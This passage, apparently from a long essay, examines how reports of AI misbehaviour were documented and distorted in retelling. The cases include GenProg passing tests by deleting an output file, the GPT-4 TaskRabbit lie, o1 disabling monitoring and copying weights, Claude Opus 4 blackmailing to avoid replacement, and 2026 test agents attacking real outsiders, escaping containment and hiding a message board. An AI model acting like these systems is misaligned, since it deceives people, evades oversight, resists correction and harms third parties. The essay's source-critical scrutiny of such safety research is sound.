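Lenat himself raised a different doubt, about how much the programs had contributed. AM, his earlier program, rediscovered prime numbers by making small changes to pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lenat concluded that AM had succeeded because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that many of the changes produced meaningful ideas. When he applied the same method to heuristics, it almost always produced useless rules, so he designed a new language for Eurisko in which changes would more often make sense. The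 year after the Eurisko paper, he and John Seely Brown returned to the subject in an article cautiously titled *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Some of the discovery thus came from a person's choice of language, which the 60/40 division may not fully reflect.

In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, White_Flame found the code of both programs in a public archive of old Stanford files, along with files on Traveller. Lenat's files had been password-protected while he was alive. Someone later ran Eurisko in a modern version of its programming system "with almost no changes". This shows that the program existed and worked, but White_Flame doesn't report reproducing the winning fleets or the self-crediting heuristic. A rerun would also lack Lenat's morning selections. An easier test would be to play the 1981 fleet, whose full design appeared in print, against typical fleets under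 that year's rules.

### The repair that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution, much as Thompson evolved his circuits. According to squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, candidate repairs that pass more tests get a higher fitness, and the search stops when one fixes the bug and "retains all required functionality". But GenProg checks functionality only by running the tests, so it can't distinguish a working repair from one that passes them without working.

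In the usual story, GenProg was repairing a program, and a test compared the program's output with a file containing the correct output. GenProg's repair deleted the file and made the program print nothing, so the comparison found no difference. People who give a source usually cite a 2013 conference paper, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call To Arms*, by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators. The source is therefore first-hand, but it is not mainly a report of an experiment. squaresLab's *GenProg-related publications* lists it under broad overviews and high-level arguments.

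Retellings of the GenProg story name no program, bug or number of runs. They also don't explain how the test passed with a file missing, or where the instruction to delete the file came from. Ordinary file-comparison tools report an error when a file is missing, so the test must have ignored the error or treated the missing file as empty. GenProg mostly deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, so the faulty program probably already contained an instruction that could remove a file. Neither omission makes the story unlikely, but saying that GenProg "learned" to delete files would be an exaggeration, because it starts a new search for each bug and carries nothing over from one repair to the next.

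Better evidence of the same weakness comes from a 2015 study, which re-examined the published repairs by GenProg and two similar tools and found that the great majority were incorrect. Some of the tests checked only whether the program had finished with exit code 0, the usual signal of success. For example, if a program should print the greatest common divisor of two numbers but gets stuck in a loop afterwards, a repair that makes it quit at once without printing anything would pass such a test.

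### Which cases can serve as existence proofs

The Tetris pause is the best documented of these cases. Murphy published his code, and the emulator always gives the same result for the same button presses, so anyone with his recorded output can watch the pause happen. It shows that a search can satisfy an inferred goal in an absurd way. It is a poor example of reinforcement learning, though people often cite it as one.

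The CoastRunners boat is sound evidence that specification gaming can happen in reinforcement learning, because OpenAI, which ran the experiment, described it promptly and showed it on video. Anyone retelling the story should cite OpenAI's post directly.

Eurisko's tournament victories are also well documented, since opponents and organisers witnessed them, but they show that a person and a program together can exploit a set of rules. The story of the self-crediting heuristic needs more support. If somebody finds the heuristic in the recovered files or reproduces it, it will be an excellent example from the early 1980s. Until then, the story is closer to Dietterich's account of the bubbles than to a published experiment, because it is a credible report from the person responsible.

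The account of GenProg's deletion is also credible, but it is too little evidence to support an argument alone, and newer cases can now be used instead. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard set of programming tasks. Another AI model reviewed the attempts and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The closest replacement for the GenProg account is the case in *SysAdmin* in which GPT-5.2 deleted a test script, because the researchers kept a log of each step.

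## Facebook's negotiating chatbots of 2017

Little has been published about the GenProg repair, so outsiders can hardly check it. Facebook's researchers, by contrast, published their chatbot experiment, its fault and the fix in June 2017. Yet about six weeks later, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down the bots in alarm because they had invented their own language.

### The experiment

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, describes programs that bargain in English. Two players must divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the objects, which add up to 10 for the whole set, and the researchers chose the values so that the two players could never both score 10. If the players make no deal, or record different deals, both score zero.

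In one game, the players had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the program, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. To its human partner, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The program held out for the book and the hat and scored 10, while the person took the balls and scored 6.

The researchers paid people online to play the game with each other and collected 5,808 conversations. They first trained a neural network to imitate these by predicting each next word. It wrote fluent English but conceded too easily. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, having it negotiate against a copy of the imitation model with the points from each deal as its reward. They also made the program plan ahead by drafting ten candidates for each message, simulating five endings to the conversation for each candidate, and sending the one with the best expected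 score.

The table shows how the four versions did against people, with a failed negotiation counting as zero.

| Version | Program's average score | Human partner's average score | Games ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

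The last version beat its human partners, and in the games that ended in a deal it averaged 8.0 to their 7.1. But so many games ended without a deal that both sides' overall averages fell below the 6.0 that people averaged when they played each other. The claim in Facebook's blog post that its best bot "matched" human negotiators was therefore true only in comparison with the people it played.

### Why the wording drifted

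The cause is how reinforcement learning gives credit. After each practice conversation, the training software compares the learner's points with the average so far. If the average is 5 and the learner scored 8, the last word it wrote gets a credit of 3, and the word ten places earlier gets 3 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.8. Words with positive credit become more likely in future. If the learner scores below average, the credits are negative and the words become less likely. The credit does not depend on whether the words form an English sentence.

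A bot that is still learning might happen to write "balls balls balls" when it wants three balls. A fixed partner that only imitates people has not seen such a message before and will probably respond badly, so the phrase gains the bot few points. But if the partner is also learning, and gives up the balls in a deal that suits both sides, training makes both the phrase and the response more likely. After thousands of conversations, the bots could have a convention that no person taught them. Their wording could also degrade without any such gain, because repetition doesn't lower a bot's score if it gets the same deal.

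Lewis and colleagues mentioned the drift in one sentence of their paper. They found that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language", so they kept one fixed. During training, they also added one round of imitating the human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Facebook wrote in its 14 June post that this second measure was "to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language".

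These measures reduced the drift but did not remove it. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. The researchers pointed out that the increase might partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Few people who negotiated with the programs seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

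### Whether the drift was specification gaming

The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, but they scored the bots only on their deals. Two bots that reached good deals in unreadable messages would therefore have met the stated objective but defeated its purpose, which is specification gaming. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, described the drift from English in similar terms, writing in a public post that Netimperative reproduced that agents "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". The remedy also fits this description, since more training on the same score would not have restored the English.

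It is unclear whether the bots scored well when their language drifted from English. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes still ended in successful negotiations, but nobody seems to have published the scores. The one widely quoted conversation has twelve messages and no deal. The Facebook case is therefore a probable but thinly documented example of specification gaming.

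The same paper contains a better example of specification gaming, in which the bots trained to score points learned to exploit a weakness of their practice partner. They tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and the imitation model they practised against gave in. The version with reinforcement learning and planning reached a deal with that model in 94.4 percent of games. With people it reached a deal in 57.2 percent, because they often preferred zero points to giving in to such a stubborn partner.

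The first reports paid more attention to the bots learning "to deceive", as Lewis and colleagues put it. In one game, a bot that valued only the hats first asked for the books too, then gave them up as a concession. This is less clearly specification gaming, because the researchers wanted the bots to bargain hard and people use the same trick.

### From a buried line to an emergency

The AFP news agency's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) covered the research on 14 June, the day of the blog post, and described the feigned interest. Within two days Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had picked out the sentence about language, calling it "a buried line" in the report, according to Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017). On 19 June The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) described the result as mostly gibberish.

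LaFrance published the now-famous dialogue on 20 June. One bot, Bob, writes lines such as "i can i i everything else", and the other, Alice, answers that "balls have zero to me", with "to me" repeated. The linguist Mark Liberman posted his answers to her questions the same day in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He accepted that people could call this a language, as they do machine language, but doubted that it had the structure of a human one. He expected it to leave no descendants and called it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident".

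Early coverage was fairly calm. On 14 July the design magazine Co.Design published an article by Mark Wilson on whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. In the text, Wilson explained that Facebook had chosen to have its bots write plain English. But the introduction, preserved in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, said that the researchers had noticed the new language, and continued, "Then they stopped it." Readers could easily take "it" to mean the AI.

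Two weeks later the coverage was no longer ambiguous. IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (28 July 2017) described the system as "so good at its job that the plug was pulled". In the meantime Elon Musk had warned American governors that AI threatened civilisation, Mark Zuckerberg had called such talk irresponsible, and Musk had replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. Thubron's *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language* presented the chatbots as a sign that Musk might be right.

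*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces how the story reached India. Most Indian outlets took it from the news agency IANS, which cited Tech Times. Tech Times had linked to Inquisitr, which used selected lines from Co.Design. IANS placed the incident a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, although the chatbot paper came out more than a month before the quarrel.

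A small copying error also helps to show which outlets relied on which. In The Atlantic's transcript, Bob writes "i can i i everything else". Co.Design printed "I can can I I everything else", and the BBC's article has the same extra "can". The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down* (2017) has the longer transcript without the extra "can".

By 1 August, the Sun was asking whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*

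### The corrections

On the evening of 31 July, Batra called some of the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as unplugging an AI, since otherwise every researcher who stops a job on a machine would be shutting down AI. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) corrected the story for Gizmodo the same day. The BBC published an explanation by Chris Baraniuk on 1 August, which Citi FM reprinted as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017).

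Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He explained that in some early experiments the bots had come to use words in ways that people wouldn't, so the team stopped those experiments and used established techniques to keep later ones in English.

Parts of the story are true. The quoted dialogue is genuine, and the researchers did stop some runs and change the set-up. The word "language" also has some basis, since Lewis said that the bots had "in some sense" a simple one. But the researchers were not frightened, and the work continued. Lewis and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of a Copenhagen conference that September. The bots were never part of a product, and their language was not secret in any useful sense, because the researchers had every message and the company had given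 an example to a journalist.

The corrections introduced new mistakes. The Register wrote that Facebook had found and fixed a "software bug", but the software worked as written, and the fault was in what the researchers rewarded. The BBC wrote that Facebook had programmed the bots to experiment with language, which was closer to what the researchers were trying to prevent. McKay repeated Co.Design's statement that the system was a generative adversarial network, which is a different method in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

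Several corrections also presented the dialogue as an efficient shorthand. Batra had illustrated the idea for Co.Design by saying that a bot might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, but this was not a translation of anything Bob or Alice wrote. Alice's messages are long and hardly change. Liberman compared them with the repetitive text that Google Translate produced at the time when people fed it nonsense, so some of the repetition may have meant nothing. Without the scores or an analysis of many conversations, nobody can tell how much of the repetition was a code.

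Old versions of the story stayed in circulation. The Independent added a note explaining that the researchers had not been afraid, but its headline still describes robots "shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language". On 2 August, IANS reported Batra's complaint in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), but in the same sentence repeated the claim that Facebook had shut down one of its AI systems. The claim spread on social media again in July 2021, and USA Today published a new fact check.

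### Moltbook and the borrowed plot

Moltbook is a discussion site on which only AI agents may post. Early in 2026, screenshots spread in which agents seemed to want private channels, and one technology site reported that an AI had called on others to invent a secret language. A researcher who checked the most widely shared screenshots found that two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

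Kahn also explained why any genuine posts would differ from the 2017 drift. Training was still changing Facebook's bots, strengthening whatever wording went with good deals, while the internal settings of the models on Moltbook no longer changed. Those models had, however, learned from huge amounts of human writing, including science fiction and, Batra thought, news reports about the Facebook bots. If so, the exaggerated story may have influenced any genuine posts. Batra called this "an echo of an echo of an echo". Nobody has tested the idea, but it is a reason to be careful when a language model produces a plot that newspapers have already printed.

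### The simulated towns and GlossoGen

The stories of September 2026 have a stronger factual basis. Emergence, a New York company, ran eight simulated towns of ten agents each for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mix. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the share of messages the researchers could not understand approached 55 percent in the Gemini town and 50 percent in the GPT town. It reached 20 percent in the DeepSeek town and mostly stayed below 5 percent in the Qwen and Mistral towns.

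The headline gives the agents a motive, but the phrases Fernández de Lis explains don't suggest one, and they are the kind that people in an office might coin. In the GPT town, "clean null" came to mean a checked absence of any signal, which the agents treated as evidence. Claude agents used "name-first" to mean taking responsibility for a claim by signing it. In the mixed town, "cold read" meant an independent check, and agents used it 1,472 times. Miranda's *La IA ya creó su propio idioma secreto* (2026) appeared the same day under a headline stating that experts could not decipher the language. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) followed the next morning.

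SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) argues that the phrases are compressed English rather than a cipher, because a reader who learns the parts can work out the whole. For example, one Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands", which makes sense once the reader knows what a cold read is and that the paper had survived three independent reviews. The towns also had a reputation system, so the agents had reason to talk a lot about records and trust.

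That explanation is convincing for the published examples, but those are the ones somebody managed to explain, and it may not hold for the other unreadable messages. By late September Emergence had announced the full transcripts but not released them, so outsiders could not check how reviewers judged a message unreadable. The result also qualifies Kahn's argument, because these models were finished products too, yet phrases spread among them, presumably through the agents' messages and stored memories. A group can therefore develop jargon without any change to the models. This was not a repeat of the Facebook case, though, because no reward for deals or anything else was training the jargon into the models.

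Researchers can also produce such drift on purpose. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), by Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and Hale Sirin, introduces GlossoGen, an open platform for controlled experiments. In one scenario, an agent tends a sick alien while another, playing the doctor, sends instructions. The patient gets worse as they talk, so both have a reason to shorten their messages. The researchers can repeat the game to see what conventions appear. By default the agents cannot run code or reach anything outside the game. The drift here has a known cause, and news reports such as *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) exaggerated little, since the researchers' own title was nearly as strong.

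They study the subject because people often supervise AI agents by reading the agents' messages, and this fails if the messages are unreadable, whether or not any agent is trying to hide something. They cite one case that did involve hiding. During a cybersecurity test, a team of OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared methods of attack on a message board, where they also developed shorthand. According to Schmidt Sciences, a second-hand source for the incident, the agents hid the board but used the shorthand for convenience.

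## Safety tests of language models as reported and as run

Facebook's researchers described the drift in their bots' English in one sentence of a paper, and reporters added the rest of the story. The most repeated story about GPT-4 also began with a short summary. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, which describes one test in five lines. The model messages a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asks whether it is a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", writes that it should make up an excuse, and then tells the worker that it has a vision impairment. The last line reads, "The human then provides the results."

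### The TaskRabbit test step by step

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the test before OpenAI released GPT-4 to find out whether the model could copy itself and obtain resources without human help. The fullest record is *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page document that ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, published after the story drew more attention than it had expected.

Most of the plan came from the prompt. It told the model that it could not process images and so could not solve CAPTCHAs, and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening an account there required solving a CAPTCHA, so the model's task was "to hire a human to make a 2Captcha account". The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit account, an email address, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with a balance of $250.

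ARC had not yet built a tool for the model to use a web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed, described each page to it in text, and was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear. The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and sent the email address and password for the new account. Sixteen minutes after first saying hello, the worker reported that the account was ready.

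When the model then went to check that the account worked, the login page showed another CAPTCHA. The model wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to "another instance of myself", although a copy could not have seen the picture either. The researcher replaced this step with "I cannot solve Captchas. However my Tasker does know how to solve Captchas." The model continued on its own from there. It went back to the chat, apologised for the bother and sent a screenshot of the CAPTCHA, which the worker solved.

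The site responded with a second CAPTCHA, and when the model took it to the worker, the worker asked whether the model was a robot. The model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then wrote the message about its eyesight. Nobody wrote either passage for it. The worker solved the second puzzle too. The model gave the worker five stars and a 10 percent tip before it went back to the login page, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher did not want to trouble the worker again and stopped. The system card's last line is true, but the model never got into the account.

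### What the retellings changed

Within days, Vice ran the story under the headline *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*. The headline reverses the order of events, since the worker had accepted and finished the original job before eyesight came up. Vice worked from the system card alone and admitted that some details were unclear. It also reported ARC's overall finding, omitted from many later retellings, that the versions of GPT-4 ARC tested were ineffective at copying themselves and obtaining resources.

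Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* describes the model as pretending to be a blind worker on the site, but the model was the customer. The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot lied "to protect itself", but the transcript mentions no danger to the model. Futurism wrongly reported that testers had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot. The system card's phrase "when prompted to reason out loud" can be misread this way. The testers prompted the model to write down its reasoning, and the model wrote the words about hiding in response.

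ARC's own first report was not very clear either. METR, as the evaluation team is now called, dates its first update on these tests to 17 March 2023. The blogger thinkingaides points out in *Modern-day Ghost Stories* that, in the report's visible text, the model navigated to the TaskRabbit website and created a task. Only a note shown when hovering over the text explained that a researcher had simulated the browser. The blogger had started looking into the story after reading a book by the journalist Gary Rivlin, who called the hiring and the lie perhaps the "most frightening" of the findings. The blogger wondered how a program that could not pass a CAPTCHA had managed to pay anyone, which the debit card explained.

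According to thinkingaides, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that GPT-4 had received massive human support. People who defend the usual summary reply that no researcher suggested the lie. The six pages support both points. The story does not show a model working out its own way round an obstacle, because the prompt supplied the idea of hiring somebody and the researcher supplied the idea of going back to the worker. It does show that a model can produce a convincing false excuse when a question threatens its task.

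Even the second claim needs some care. The prompt had given the model a false human name, so it was already playing a human customer when the question came. The withheld parts of the prompt could also have encouraged secrecy. The example comes from a single run, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no figure for how often the model lied when asked. A footnote in the report warns that the examples throughout its system card are "cherry picked".

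Some corrections go too far. thinkingaides wrote that the model lied only after ARC's staff directed it to log into the account. In the transcript, the model decides on its own to log in, and the researcher intervenes only after it gets stuck. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, thinkingaides describes this correctly and makes the useful point that the model had completed its assigned task before anyone asked it an awkward question.

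### How OpenAI's o1 "copied itself"

On 5 December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a paper on several models, including OpenAI's o1. The newsletter Transformer covered it in *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down*, which said that o1 had attempted to copy itself when it thought it was at risk. According to the article, in 5 percent of cases o1 tried to switch off the mechanism that monitored it, and in 2 percent it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, over those of the model due to replace it.

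The next day the newsletter's author added what the article had missed, apologised, and left the original text up. In most of these tests, Apollo had given o1 a goal, such as maximising the number of protected areas for endangered species, and told it that nothing else mattered and it must succeed "at all cost". The model then read documents in which the organisation running it wanted the opposite and planned to shut it down. Without the "at all cost" instruction, o1 tried to disable the monitoring less than 1 percent of the time and never tried to copy itself.

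TIME explained that the files the models copied could not have been their own, because Apollo's researchers had no access to the models' real files. It reported that Apollo ran each test hundreds of times per model, and that the models tried to copy themselves in 0.3 to 10 percent of runs, depending on the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, wrote that Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic.

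The denial, which most retellings include, is better supported than the copying. When the testers confronted the models about what they had done, o1 confessed about 20 percent of the time, while two of the others confessed more than 80 percent of the time.

The Transformer article still treated the result as important, because it is quite normal to tell a model to reach a goal at all costs, and Apollo had never told o1 to evade oversight. This is a fair point about the instruction but less persuasive about the whole situation, which also required a memo announcing the shutdown and a set of controls within the model's reach. Apollo itself called these tests of capability, which show what a model can work out and do, not how inclined it is to do it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, told TIME that such results are fragile and "often wrong by 50%", though usually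 not by 90%.

The story reappeared about seven months later, when the AFP article *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025) reported on 29 June 2025 that o1 had tried to move itself to outside computers and had denied this when "caught red-handed". A post on X on 7 July, which NewsX reproduced, made nearly the same claim in one sentence. Given its wording and date, the post may well derive from the AFP article. Neither the article nor the post mentioned the instruction or the 2 percent.

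Other outlets then treated the result as news. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI’s o1 model tried to copy itself during shutdown tests* calls the tests "recent" and attributes the information to "internal reports", although Apollo's paper had been public since December. DESIblitz, citing unnamed sources, reported that the transfer was "detected and stopped mid-operation", which can't be right because no real transfer was under way. Like the vault and the robot tanks in the tank legend, this detail has no source and answers the listener's next question, in this case why o1 is not loose on the internet.

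### Claude and the engineer who did not exist

In May 2025 Anthropic described a blackmail test in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, they told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It made the threat in 84 percent of runs even when the emails stated that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

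The figure has to be read with the next paragraph of the card. The model strongly preferred to argue its case by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. To get blackmail, the testers built a scenario in which its only options were blackmail and accepting replacement. The 84 percent is the rate within that narrow scenario, while the card's description of such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" refers to how much work it took to create such situations. Anthropic added that the model nearly always acted openly.

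Most news reports included the facts but arranged them badly. Fortune (2025) called the test fictional at the start of its article. The Fox Business headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, is about real developers, and readers learn below it that the emails and the affair were fabricated. Urbain's article opened with Claude having "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". Fortune's copy of that article mentions stress tests in its headline but explains them only after several paragraphs. A reader who remembers the opening will remember a blackmailed engineer, but the engineer and the affair were fictional, and nobody was about to switch off the model over these emails.

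Unlike the Air Force's rogue drone test, this test took place, and the testers published the set-up and the rate of blackmail. The popular version is therefore exaggerated rather than apocryphal. Its most important omission is that the model lacked alternatives. Testers have a good reason to limit a model's options, because they want to know the worst it might do, but blackmail under those conditions is a different worry from blackmail by a model that could have sent a polite email instead.

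| Test | What the testers told the model | How often | What was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 lies to a worker, 2023 | Hire a person to open an account | One published run | The worker, the website and the payment |
| o1 disables monitoring, 2024 | Reach the goal at all cost | 5%, or under 1% without that instruction | Nothing outside the test |
| o1 tries to copy itself, 2024 | Reach the goal at all cost | 2%, or never without that instruction | Nothing outside the test |
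| Claude Opus 4 blackmails, 2025 | Consider the long-term consequences for its goals | 84% | Nothing outside the test |

According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later said it believed the blackmail came originally from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that newer models no longer show the behaviour. In a later post on its alignment blog, the company claimed only to have made substantial progress.

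The 2025 system card contains a smaller but better-checked example of the same mechanism. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably because the training data included published transcripts from that study. Anthropic verified that this happened only in specific, rare contexts and added measures that largely removed it. This lends some support to Batra's suspicion about Moltbook, that models might act out the news stories they had read.

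### The 2026 incidents that reached outsiders

The TaskRabbit worker was a real person whom the testers had hired. In 2026, models under test began to act against outsiders whom the testers had not chosen.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the internet, in ten of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but wrote that several cases came close.

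Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models for none in 44 runs. These counts allow only a rough comparison, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and agents in later runs found and used them, so the nine Mythos 5 cases are partly the spread of a single case. AISI declined to estimate how likely the behaviour would be under other conditions.

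Those conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the filters that normally block harmful requests. In some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but in others it misbehaved even with proper instructions. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but nobody told it to leave outsiders alone either, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

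Reporters covered the case more accurately than they had covered the o1 tests, perhaps because AISI had put its caveats in the announcement. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* poorly describes a test in which the agents took no such action in 112 of the 122 runs, but the article includes AISI's statement that there was no clear sign of the same activity outside testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gave the number of actions and explained the permissive set-up.

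This evidence is stronger than a test transcript alone because other people were involved. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, and the logs then showed what the agents had done and in what order. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. The blackmail test had no outsider who could confirm or dispute what happened. AISI also reported that it had not monitored the exercise as it ran, a lapse that an institution has little reason to invent.

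It is unclear from the logs what the model took to be real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a line in which the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

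### What replays can correct

Anthropic publicly revised its account of what its models had believed. Anthropic (2026) examined four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July the company had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

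The researchers changed their conclusion because of replays, in which they restarted a model from a chosen point in the log, edited the evidence it saw, and watched whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model wrote more about possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to judge the evidence real than the model had been during the incident. The model had apparently been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

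In another of the four incidents, an internal research model realised partway through that its target was real and stopped at once. But it carried on attacking in most of the replays, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. An accurate account of the original log alone would give a false idea of how the model tends to behave. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

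These experiments also have limits. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the rebuilt test. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, but this gave only weak evidence about whether they believed what they stated.

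The first scan of the logs covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access, where the fourth incident was later found. A second scan covered 481 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and found no other incidents of similar severity. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Outsiders are therefore much better able to examine what happened than in the TaskRabbit case, where the prompts were redacted.

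Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks, and it now sets requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour.

### The cases OpenAI has published

OpenAI's best-known incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that models under test got past the security containment and reached the internet, and that OpenAI later found more outside organisations affected than it had first announced. This incident is easy to confuse with others from that summer. In OpenAI's case the models broke out of containment, in Anthropic's a connection had been left open by mistake, and in AISI's the models had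 internet access by design.

In September OpenAI began to publish incidents regularly. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for staff to report safety problems. Forlini (2026) wrote in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that these were the first reports under a new disclosure framework. The word "rogue" in that headline can cover anything from a model ignoring a limit to a break-in, though it suggests rebellion. Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data.

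Each published case names a responsible company, and often an affected organisation that could object if the account were wrong. The list is much less reliable as a count of incidents. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Reuters revealed another incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki forum, that OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

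## What experiments and citation studies show about retelling

Reporters who retold Apollo's tests of o1 often left out the instruction to succeed "at all cost". Psychologists have studied omissions like this since 1902, when William Stern had people pass a report from one to the next and recorded what changed. Other researchers have since checked how often published papers misstate the sources they cite, and how language models change the research they summarise. None of these researchers followed a story about AI, so their work shows which changes are common in retelling but not how any particular AI story changed.

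### Chains of retelling

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, reported the most famous early experiments on retelling in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In serial reproduction, one person reads a story and writes it out from memory, and each later person does the same with the previous person's version. In repeated reproduction, one person recalls the same story several times, sometimes months apart. According to Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a guide to running such experiments online, the memories took on features of the participants' own culture.

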